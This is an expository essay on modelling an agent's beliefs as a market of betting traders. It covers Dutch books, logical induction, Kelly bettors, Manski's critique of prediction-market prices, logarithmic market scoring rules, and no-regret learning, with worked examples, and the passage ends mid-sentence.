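# Markets of traders as models of agents, from prediction markets to logical induction

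## What does it mean to treat one agent as a market?

A prediction market is an exchange where people bet on uncertain events. The usual contract is a share that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If shares in "it will rain tomorrow" trade at 70 cents, people commonly read the price as the market's probability of rain, 70%. No participant has to hold that opinion. Some may think rain is nearly certain while others doubt it, and their trading sets the price.

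The market model of an agent represents the beliefs of a single reasoner, rather than a crowd, as prices on an exchange where many simple traders bet. The reasoner might be a person, a computer program or an idealised mathematician. Its confidence in rain is the price of the rain share, and it changes its mind when a trade changes that price. Researchers have worked the idea out most fully for beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) attaches a share to every sentence of a formal language. A probability of 50% on a given day means that anyone may buy the share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 50 cents that day.

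### Shares, prices and traders

Expected value links price to belief. To someone who thinks rain is 70% likely, a rain share is worth 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0, or 70 cents on average. That person expects to gain from buying at 65 cents or selling at 75, and has no reason to do either at exactly 70. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the simplest case, in which a credence (degree of belief) of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. A seller takes the price today and owes $1 if the event happens. Since sellers don't need to own shares first, people who doubt the event can move the price as easily as people who are confident in it.

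A trader in this model is a rule for what to buy and sell at given prices. It need not have opinions or goals. One rule might buy rain shares whenever they cost less than 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a rule that has no view about the weather. It compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it will not rain"), then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. It makes money from the difference between two prices that should be equal.

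Each trader also has a budget, the most it may lose. The budget limits how far a trader can push a price, so the market's beliefs depend on its wealth distribution (how much money each trader has), roughly as a committee's views depend on its members' credibility. Two markets with the same traders and the same news can show different prices if their wealth distributions differ.

Every trade needs a counterparty, which in many designs is a market maker, a mechanism that sets prices and accepts trades at them. When the prices represent a reasoner's beliefs, it is natural to count the market maker's losses as the reasoner's. Bad beliefs then cost the reasoner money, and the classical arguments about rationality start from that cost.

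### The standard picture of a rational agent

Economists and decision theorists usually describe an ideally rational agent by two things, a coherent set of probabilities and a complete ordering of preferences.

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability and respect every logical relation between sentences. The first axiom is that every probability lies between 0 and 1. The second is that a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. The third is that if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, some authors strengthen the second axiom so that every logical truth, or even every necessary truth, must have probability 1. This choice matters a great deal for a reasoner with limited time.

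The best-known argument for the probability axioms is that anyone who violates them is open to a sure loss. Suppose a market prices "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 60 cents each, and a share pays $1 if its outcome happens. Either price could be sensible alone, but a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one share will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever the weather. If the prices were 45 cents each, the trader could buy both shares for 90 cents and collect $1. Only prices that sum to exactly $1 prevent a sure profit from both kinds of trade.

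Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology gives an example in which an agent believes both a sentence and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent therefore pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

The same method enforces logical relations between different sentences. If A implies B, coherence requires P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, rain tomorrow morning implies rain tomorrow, so the first can't be more probable than the second. If "rain tomorrow morning" is priced at 40 cents and "rain tomorrow" at 35, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep the 5 cent difference. If it rains in the morning, the two payouts cancel. If it rains only later in the day, the trader gains another dollar. If it doesn't rain at all, neither contract pays out.

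Frank Ramsey mentioned this vulnerability only in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti developed the idea further in 1937. He identified degrees of belief with the odds at which a person would bet, and called beliefs "coherent" if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Dutch book theorem shows that any betting odds that violate the axioms allow some set of bets with a sure loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that odds which obey the axioms allow no such set, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The argument would be weak without the converse, because coherent people might be just as exposed to a sure loss.

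Ramsey and de Finetti devised the sure-loss argument for people, but it fits a market better. Critics have questioned how much the argument shows about rationality. An incoherent person can decline to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to take advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Hájek's observation that the same incoherent odds that permit a sure loss permit a sure gain if the bets run the other way. These are good objections when the agent is a person, but they are much weaker when it is a market maker that has committed to trade in either direction at its posted prices, with traders who keep whatever they win. The market maker can't refuse a bet, and the traders choose the direction.

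Preferences need a separate argument. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down axioms for preferences over lotteries, which the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* also calls ventures with random prospects. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or counts them as equally good. Another rules out circular preferences. Two more govern how the ranking of lotteries responds when their probabilities change or when they are mixed with a third lottery. From these axioms they derived a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If an agent is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then its utility for $40 is exactly halfway between its utilities for nothing and $100.

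There is a sure-loss argument here too, called the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap around the cycle and end up with the option it started with, three cents poorer. The argument rules out cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. People sometimes confuse the two claims.

### Why a bounded reasoner cannot meet the standard

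*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of π is. Most people have no idea and would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. That seems right, but it conflicts with standard probability theory, which requires giving the correct digit probability 1 because its value follows logically from the definition of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues show why with an earlier digit, the 87,653rd. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a mathematical fact, so every sentence implies it, including 1+1=2. By the rule for implications, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ). A coherent reasoner is certain that 1+1=2, so it must be equally certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation shows that P(φ) must be 0, so the reasoner can't answer 10% in either case.

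Probability theory was designed for uncertainty about facts that have to be observed, such as how a coin landed, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on new observations. Someone who does not know a digit of π, by contrast, could calculate it with enough paper, without observing anything new. Full coherence leaves no room for uncertainty of this kind, because it presupposes logical omniscience, the knowledge of every logical consequence of what one already knows. I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Leonard Savage later illustrated it with an example that Hacking quotes in a paper on the subject. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

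The weaker second axiom, under which only the tautologies of propositional logic need have probability 1, allows a price of 10 cents on φ but doesn't prevent the sure loss. A trader who has computed the digit buys the share if the digit is a 7 and sells it otherwise, and profits either way. The weaker standard is also hard to meet. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a proof that spotting a Dutch book is computationally hard even in propositional logic. The proof uses n short clauses of the form "p and not q and r", with a bet on each that costs $1 and pays n+1 dollars if the clause is true. Buying all n bets guarantees a profit exactly when at least one clause must be true, that is, when the clauses joined by "or" form a tautology. Nobody knows a fast general method for recognising tautologies.

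Worse, the sure-loss argument can recommend the wrong belief. Suppose a reasoner must post a price for φ, and the only trader knows the digit. If the reasoner posts 10 cents, matching its own probability for φ, it loses 90 cents if the digit is a 7 and 10 cents if it is not, for an expected loss of 18 cents. If it posts zero, it loses a dollar one time in ten, for an expected loss of 10 cents. It therefore expects to lose less by posting zero, even though it has no grounds for being certain that φ is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cases like this and concludes that betting odds and reasonable belief can differ when the subject is logic.

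One fix is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Hacking proposed a relaxation along these lines in 1967. It leaves open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found, which is when a bounded reasoner needs them.

The market model is appealing mainly because it offers a different way to correct incoherence, which is to let traders profit from it. Suppose contracts on "rain" and "no rain" each pay a dollar if correct, and both trade at 60 cents. A trader can profit by selling both, which pushes their prices down until they sum to a dollar. Prices therefore come to satisfy the logical relations that some trader with money can detect, but may violate others until a trader finds them. Logical induction builds on this idea by requiring only that no efficiently computable trader make unbounded gains while risking a bounded loss.

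### Describing an agent and building one

"The agent is a market" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

On the most modest reading, treating an agent as a market means modeling its beliefs with a collection of traders and budgets that produces prices matching the agent's probabilities as they change. *Logical Induction* models only beliefs. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences and, as Garrabrant and colleagues state, makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next.

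To describe an agent's choices, the parts of the model must have preferences as well as place bets. A 70% price on rain is compatible with taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, depending on how much the agent minds getting wet. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses parts that each have their own utility function, and argues that groups of them can represent the consistent preferences of a whole agent. A trader that only compares a sentence with its double negation has no utility function, so a theorem about one kind of part does not automatically apply to the other.

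A stronger reading is that the agent physically contains a market, with separate components that compete or bargain. This can be false even when the more modest readings are exactly right. Garrabrant and colleagues, for instance, invite the reader to picture their reasoner as one person with a very large spreadsheet, who fills in a column of probabilities each day. Wentworth, by contrast, bets that a full map of a human brain would more likely reveal several negotiating optimisers than a single one. Settling that bet would require examining the brain's internal structure, because one mechanism can produce the same choices as a committee and the argument about representation can't distinguish between them.

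### What "unitary" means

An agent is unitary if one coherent set of beliefs and one complete set of preferences can describe its behaviour. People call agents non-unitary for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

Writers who treat an agent as a market often mean only that it has many parts inside. A market that prices rain at 70 cents and no rain at 30 has many traders, but an outsider who saw only those prices could not tell it from one careful forecaster. By the definition just given, such an agent may still be unitary in its behaviour. Having many parts makes it non-unitary only in a looser sense, which concerns its mechanism.

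An agent may instead have incoherent beliefs as a whole, like the market that priced rain and no rain at 60 cents each. It doesn't need inner parts for this. A person may hold two conflicting opinions because they have never compared them. Anyone who gives a probability of 1/10 to a remote digit of π being 7 is also incoherent, because the digit's value is logically determined.

The remaining failure is that the preferences of the whole may be incomplete. Wentworth's example is a diner who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The diner isn't indifferent, because an indifferent diner would make either swap if it were free. No money pump works on the diner, because they won't make a series of swaps that leads back to the pizza they started with, but no ordinary utility function over toppings describes their preferences. Economists have long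 taken such agents seriously. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that any two alternatives are comparable.

Preferences may also depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Someone who knows only which city the traveller is in now cannot predict the next choice. Wentworth treats the route as a hidden state, and argues that a market's wealth distribution is one too. Past trades determine which traders hold the money today, so two markets with identical prices may respond differently to the same offer. A market therefore does not in general have a utility function.

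## How do many traders' bets become one probability?

How far a trader moves a price depends on her belief, her budget and her attitude to risk. If two equally rich traders both give rain an 80% chance, the more cautious one will buy fewer rain shares at 60 cents. Calculating a price from traders' beliefs therefore requires a rule for how they bet, and different rules can give quite different prices for the same beliefs.

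### Kelly bettors

A trader who wants the highest expected profit should stake everything whenever the price differs from her belief. But if she does this repeatedly, she will eventually lose a bet and, with it, all her money. A Kelly bettor instead chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) explain in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that, over a long enough series of gambles, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than an otherwise identical trader who follows a different rule.

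Suppose trader i has wealth w_i and believes that the event has probability p_i, and a share costs p. If she buys x shares, she will have w_i + (1 − p)x if the event happens and w_i − px if it doesn't. A negative x means selling. She chooses x to maximise

p_i ln(w_i + (1 − p)x) + (1 − p_i) ln(w_i − px).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to x is zero, so

p_i(1 − p) / (w_i + (1 − p)x) = (1 − p_i)p / (w_i − px).

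Solving for x gives her demand:

x_i = w_i(p_i − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The size of the trade is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between belief and price.

The market clears when traders want to buy exactly as many shares as other traders want to sell, so that the demands sum to zero. Every demand has the same denominator, which drops out and leaves Σ w_i(p_i − p) = 0. Rearranging,

p = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i.

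The clearing price is the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The price is 60 cents. At that price the first trader wants 50 × 0.2 / 0.24, or about 41.7 shares, which cost her $25. The second wants to sell the same number. He receives the $25 and will owe $41.67 if it rains, so he risks $16.67, a third of his wealth. If the first trader had $75 and the second $25, the price would be 70 cents, even with the same two probabilities.

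This derivation assumes that traders take the price as given and learn nothing from it. In practice, many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λp_i + (1 − λ)p, a weighted average of her own belief and the market price. The price is still a weighted mean of the traders' original beliefs, but each trader's weight is her wealth multiplied by her λ. If the trader who believes 0.8 bets at half strength, she counts as if she had $25, and the price falls from 60 cents to about 53.

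### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski objected that people were reading prices as probabilities without any theory of how traders' beliefs produce a price. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), he supplied one for traders who care only about expected profit. Each trader spends a fixed budget entirely on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. Manski assumes that there are many traders, that their beliefs vary continuously, and that the size of a trader's budget is unrelated to her belief.

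To find the price, suppose a share in "rain" costs p and a share in "no rain" costs 1 − p. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the exchange can issue them in pairs at $1 a pair without risk. If traders put a fraction f of their money on rain, each dollar bet buys, on average, f/p rain shares and (1 − f)/(1 − p) no-rain shares. These numbers must be equal because the shares come in pairs, and they are equal only when f = p. At the price p, therefore, a fraction p of the traders think rain is more likely than p. If the price is 33 cents, a third of the traders think rain is more likely than 33% and two thirds think it is less likely.

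This condition barely limits how far the beliefs can be from the price. At a price of 50 cents, half the traders might be certain that it won't rain while the other half put the chance just above 50%, which makes the mean belief about 0.25. Or half might put the chance just below 50% while the rest are certain of rain, for a mean of about 0.75. Manski shows that at a price of p, the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². This range is narrower when the price is near 0 or $1, so a price of 90 cents implies a mean between 0.81 and 0.99.

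If the two traders with $50 each stake everything rather than making Kelly bets, half the money is on each side and the price is 50 cents instead of 60. Raising the first trader's belief from 0.8 to 0.99 then has no effect on the price, because she has no more money to bet. If both were Kelly bettors, the same change would raise the price to almost 70 cents.

Letting traders learn from the price doesn't necessarily help. Manski notes that if they all move their beliefs part of the way towards the price, each stays on the same side of it and makes the same bet as before.

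### The reply

Manski circulated a first draft in 2004, and other economists soon questioned his assumption about risk. In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) argued that the price depends on both traders' risk aversion and the distribution of their beliefs. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed that if traders have logarithmic utility, which is equivalent to following the Kelly rule, the price equals their wealth-weighted mean belief. This is the same as the simple mean if wealth is unrelated to belief. Their model assumes that traders take the price as given and bet only to profit from their beliefs.

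Real traders may have other attitudes to risk, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also calculated prices for several alternatives. Their argument depends on how a trader's demand changes as her belief moves away from the price. A Kelly bettor's demand rises in a straight line. For most other risk-averse traders the line is curved, but nearly straight while beliefs stay within 10 to 20 percentage points of the price. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief. Doubling the spread widened the gap, though it stayed small for ordinary degrees of risk aversion. The gap was largest for prices near zero or $1, and for Manski's risk-neutral traders.

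Wolfers and Zitzewitz then considered the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was the more likely winner. Assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, they calculated the mean belief that would fit both figures. It was between about 54% and 59% under every combination of risk attitude and belief distribution they tried, including Manski's.

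Their other evidence came from a contest in which about 1,300 people per game estimated each American football team's chance of winning. Market prices were close to the average estimate. Where they differed, prices were further from 50 cents, as expected if traders were more cautious than Kelly bettors. The contestants were not the people trading, which weakens the comparison. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also dropped the roughly 40% of players who often answered 0 or 100%, on the grounds that these players were gambling on a prize. This could matter because extreme beliefs would pull the price away from the average, but they report that dropping these players made little qualitative difference.

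He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, later considered traders with equal wealth and the same attitude to risk, betting on an event that either happens or doesn't. They proved that the price equals the mean belief for every possible distribution of beliefs only if utility is logarithmic, as it is for Kelly bettors. They also showed that, for a standard family of utility functions and beliefs spread symmetrically around their mean, traders bolder than Kelly bettors push the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious traders push it towards zero or $1.

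Manski was right that a price alone does not reveal the traders' mean belief, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz make a good case that the two are usually close when people bet on elections or sport. This may not hold in a market that represents a single reasoner. Its traders may be simple rules that bet as if they were certain, so their implied beliefs could differ very widely. But whoever builds such a market can choose how the traders bet. If they are Kelly bettors, the price is the wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs, however much those beliefs differ.

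### A price without a matching buyer and seller

Both models assume that all trades clear at one price, but real exchanges often have separate prices for buying and selling. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract on US inflation on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. At one moment in May 2025, a "yes" share cost 32 cents and a "no" share cost 72 cents. A trader could therefore sell "yes" for only 28 cents, and the market's probability was between 28% and 32%.

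A worse problem arises when few people want to trade. If only one person knows anything about an event, nobody may be willing to take the other side, and what that person knows never affects the price. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market maker that solves this by always quoting a price. It is based on scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probability she gave to what happened. The logarithmic rule pays b ln r plus a constant, where r is that probability and b is a fixed number of dollars. In Hanson's version, anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. The newcomer receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

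The same mechanism can sell ordinary shares, and Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the formulas. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and traders hold q_i shares in outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(q_i/b).

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the rate at which C rises with q_i:

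p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

These prices always sum to $1, which rules out a Dutch book on the outcomes. Each purchase raises the price of the next share.

Suppose b is $100 and the outcomes are rain and no rain. Nobody holds any shares yet, so both prices are 50 cents and C is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A trader believes that rain has probability 0.8. To raise its price to 80 cents, she must buy x shares in rain such that exp(x/100) = 4, which gives x = 138.63. The cost function is now 100 ln 5, or $160.94, so she pays the difference of $91.63, or about 66 cents a share, which is between the old price and the new one. If it rains, she collects $138.63, for a profit of $47.00. The scoring rule gives the same profit, 100 ln(0.8/0.5).

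Her expected profit peaks at 80 cents, because every further share would cost more than it is worth to her.

| Price after her trade | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if it rains | Expected profit by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 84.73 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $16.70 |
| 80 cents | 138.63 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $19.27 |
| 90 cents | 219.72 | $160.94 | $58.78 | $14.83 |

This argument assumes that the trader cares only about expected profit, can afford the trade and will trade only once. A risk-averse trader would stop earlier. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) adds that a trader who plans to return may bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, hoping to profit when others follow.

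The market maker loses money on average if traders are better informed, but its loss has a limit. The cost function starts at b ln n. If outcome i happens, the market maker has collected C(q) − b ln n and owes q_i, so it loses q_i − C(q) + b ln n. The sum inside C(q) includes exp(q_i/b), so C(q) is at least q_i. The loss therefore cannot exceed b ln n, however many people trade. In the rain market the limit is $69.31. In a market with b = $100 on a digit of π, which has ten possible values, the market maker could lose at most about $230.

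Setting b, which Chen and Pennock call "more art than science", is a compromise between limiting the market maker's losses and preventing small bets from causing large swings in price. With b at $10, the trader could have moved the price to 80 cents for $9.16, and the market maker would have risked only $6.93.

The market maker produces a single probability, but it depends on the order in which traders arrive, so it isn't an average of their beliefs as a clearing price is. Suppose the two traders from the earlier example arrive one after the other, each trading once for expected profit and able to lose at most $50. If the one who believes 0.8 goes first, she raises the price to about 70 cents before running out of money, and the other then lowers it to 42. In the reverse order, he lowers the price to 40 cents and she raises it to 64. Further rounds of trading could change both final prices,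 but a price quoted partway through depends on who traded last.

One market maker can also cover many events at once. Rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday, for example, give four combinations, and the price of rain on Monday is the sum of the prices of the two combinations that include it. Prices built this way obey the probability axioms. Hanson (2007) proved in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that with the logarithmic rule, a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday leaves the probability of rain on Monday unchanged. When there are at least three outcomes, no other scoring rule has this property. But the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no event, and Hanson notes that updating the prices is NP-complete in the worst case, so no fast general method is known.

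### What goes into the price and what gets lost

The price depends on traders' beliefs, stakes and attitudes to risk, and an observer who sees only the price can't separate them. In an example from He and Treich, two traders put the probability of an event at 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a constant aversion to risk in dollar terms, so the price averages their log odds instead of their probabilities. If the doubter is a third as risk-averse as the believer, the price is 25 cents, and if their risk aversions are swapped, it is 75 cents.

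The price also depends on what traders stand to gain or lose outside the market. Suppose Kelly bettors have $100 each, give an event a 50% chance on average, and will each receive another $100 from elsewhere if it happens. They will want to sell shares in the event to insure against its not happening. By He and Treich's formula, the price falls to 33 cents.

The market price can differ from a probability that every trader agrees on. Suppose two traders agree that a horse has a 50% chance of winning a three-horse race, but the first trader gives the remaining horses 10% and 40%, while the second gives them 40% and 10%. If both have the same constant aversion to risk and can bet on each horse separately, the favourite's price is about 56 cents in He and Treich's analysis. If they can bet only for or against the favourite, its price is 50 cents. Kelly bettors with equal wealth would price it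 at 50 cents in either case.

Trading on real elections shows the influence of stakes. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed Kalshi's trading before the 2024 US election, using the dollar-weighted mean belief as their benchmark for a price. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the areas where they lived. Volume doesn't measure wealth, since an active trader can use the same dollar many times. Still, a poll that counted each trader once would have differed greatly from the price, which favoured Donald Trump.

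A price also doesn't show how much traders disagree. Two Kelly bettors who both give rain a probability of 0.6 produce a price of 60 cents without trading. The traders at 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same price by staking $25 and $16.67 against each other. Once the weather is known, money changes hands only between the traders who disagreed.

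## How does a betting market learn, and which traders keep their money?

When bets settle, money moves from traders whose probability for the actual outcome was below the market price to traders whose probability was above it. Among Kelly bettors, the clearing price is the wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs, so this transfer changes the next price even if no trader changes her mind.

### Settling bets as Bayes' rule

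At a price of p, a Kelly bettor with wealth w_i and belief p_i holds x_i = w_i(p_i − p)/(p(1 − p)) shares. If the event happens, she gains 1 − p on each share, which leaves her with

w_i + (1 − p)x_i = w_i p_i/p.

If it doesn't, she loses p on each and is left with w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − p). Either way, settlement multiplies her wealth by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for that outcome.

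Two traders have $50 each and give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which makes the price 60 cents. If it rains, the first ends up with 50 × 0.8/0.6, or $66.67, and the second with $33.33. If it stays dry, they end up with $25 and $75. If they bet on the next day's weather with the same beliefs, the price will be 66.7 cents after rain and 50 cents after a dry day.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule. A reasoner who thinks that one of the two traders knows the true chance of rain, but has no idea which, gives each a prior probability of 1/2. After a rainy day, the reasoner multiplies each trader's probability by the chance of rain that trader gave, then divides by the overall chance of rain, 0.6. The results are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as the traders' shares of the money. The reasoner's forecast for the next day is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is the new price. Wealth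 shares therefore work as posterior probabilities, and the initial division of the money is the prior.

As long as the traders' beliefs stay fixed, the order of events doesn't affect how much money each trader ends up with. One rainy day and one dry day leave the traders with $40 and $60, whichever day comes first.

The price moves further when the traders disagree more. When the event happens, the price rises by V/p, where V is the wealth-weighted variance of their beliefs. In the example V is 0.04, so the price rises by 0.04/0.6, or 6.7 cents.

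### A bound that holds every day

A forecaster's logarithmic loss on one day is −ln r, where r is the probability she gave to what happened. The loss is zero if she was certain of the right outcome, 0.69 if she gave it an even chance, and infinite if she was certain of the wrong one. Let L_i be trader i's total loss so far and L the market's, counting its prices as forecasts. Each settlement multiplies her share of the money by her probability over the market's, so after any number of days her share is

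w_i e^(L − L_i),

where w_i now stands for her initial share. Nobody's share can exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The difference between the market's loss and the best trader's is called regret in learning theory, where this bound was already well known. In the rain market each trader starts with half the money, so the market's total loss never exceeds the better trader's by more than ln 2, or 0.69, however long they bet. With 100 equally rich traders the bound is ln 100, or 4.6, which over 1,000 days comes to 0.0046 a day. Even if the best trader starts with only a millionth of the money, the market's total loss exceeds that trader's by at most 13.8, so a market can include a great many unpromising traders without much harm to its forecasts.

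The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, and even if the traders change their beliefs every day. It also holds on every day, whereas many guarantees for logical claims hold only in the limit.

But the bound compares the market only with its own traders, so if they are all bad forecasters, the market will be too. A market of Kelly bettors also can't beat the trader who turns out to have been best. The traders' shares of the wealth always sum to 1, so at least one trader's share is no smaller than at the start. By the same formula, her total loss is no higher than the market's.

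Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet on 150 events in turn, each with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the observed frequency (the proportion of events that had happened so far), although no individual trader learned anything. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders at that point had beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started by treating every frequency as equally likely.

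The price was less stable when traders bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. With λ at 0.2 for everyone, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. It closely matched a weighted frequency in which each event's weight falls by 4% per round, halving in about 17 rounds. An event raises the price by λV/p, where p is the price before the event and V is the variance of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A small λ shrinks each step directly, but it also keeps V high because inaccurate traders lose their money slowly. After many rounds, the higher V outweighs the smaller λ.

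The guarantee survives in a weaker form. A fractional bettor in effect acts on the blended belief λp_i + (1 − λ)p. Because the logarithm is concave, her total loss with that belief is at most λL_i + (1 − λ)L, and putting this into the bound gives

L ≤ L_i + (1/λ) ln(1/w_i).

With 100 traders and λ at 0.2, the allowance is 23 instead of 4.6. So if one trader's belief is very close to the true frequency, swings as large as those in the simulation can't go on forever.

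Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose that a trader learn her own λ. She treats herself and the market as two experts and shifts weight towards whichever has predicted better. If she starts with equal weights, the same bound ensures that she loses at most half her wealth.

### Market makers as learning algorithms

A market maker with a cost function, such as Hanson's, learns differently. Its prices depend on how many shares traders hold, and the traders' wealth matters only because it limits what they can buy. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) showed that any such market maker can serve as an algorithm for a standard problem in machine learning if its loss is bounded and its prices don't change too sharply.

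In that problem, an algorithm divides a total weight of 1 among N experts each day. Each expert then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of theirs. The algorithm has "no regret" if, whatever the losses are, its average daily loss exceeds the best expert's by an amount that shrinks to zero over time.

Chen and Vaughan treat each expert as an outcome in a market and the prices as the experts' weights. When an expert suffers a loss ℓ, their algorithm acts as if traders had sold εℓ shares in that outcome, where ε is a small number, and uses the new prices as its next weights. Selling lowers the price, so experts that do badly lose influence. With the logarithmic rule, the weight on expert i is proportional to exp(−εL_i/b), where L_i is that expert's total loss. This is the Weighted Majority algorithm.

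The limit on the market maker's loss then becomes a limit on regret. The market maker buys the shares that the imaginary traders sell, and in total it pays about ε times the algorithm's loss. If outcome i happens, those shares are worth ε times expert i's loss. The market maker can't lose more than some amount B, so the algorithm's loss exceeds expert i's by at most B/ε, plus a correction because prices move during each trade. Over T days the correction is at most εφT/2, where φ measures how sharply prices respond to trades. The best choice of ε gives

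regret ≤ √(2BφT).

For the logarithmic rule, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). With ten experts and 10,000 days, that is about 300, or 0.03 a day.

Prices that respond too sharply can cause large losses. For example, an algorithm that puts all its weight on the expert with the best record can lose every day if two experts take turns doing badly. The usual solution is to choose weights that minimise past losses plus a penalty on extreme weights. Chen and Vaughan proved that these algorithms correspond exactly to market makers with convex cost functions.

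Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, explain why cost functions should be convex. They require that splitting a purchase not change its cost, that every share always have a definite price, and that buying a bundle of shares never make that bundle cheaper. No trade may guarantee a profit, and traders must be able to move prices to match any belief. Only a convex cost function meets all these conditions. In a race with many runners, there is no known fast way to price bets such as "A beats B" with the logarithmic rule. Abernethy and colleagues designed a market maker that prices these bets efficiently by relaxing the ban on guaranteed profits, which makes its prices less coherent.

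Chen and Vaughan suggest that the link to learning helps explain why prediction markets forecast well. The experts in their theorem are the outcomes rather than the traders, so it would be a stretch to read the link as a guarantee about traders. The theorem shows that the market maker condenses a stream of trades into prices in a stable way, but the prices will carry no information if the trades carry none.

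### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

The economist Paul Cootner had made a bolder claim in 1964, that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) calls this idea the market selection hypothesis and surveys the attempts to prove it. The regret bound doesn't settle the question because it assumes Kelly bettors who reinvest everything, while investors have other attitudes to risk and spend some of their money.

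Blume and Easley (1992) found that if everyone saves by the same rule, traders who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything. If nobody does this, the winners need not be the most accurate traders. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, the accurate ones drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that only patience and beliefs determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.

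Attitudes to risk drop out for the following reason. In complete markets, traders exchange claims on the future until their marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more consumption) satisfy

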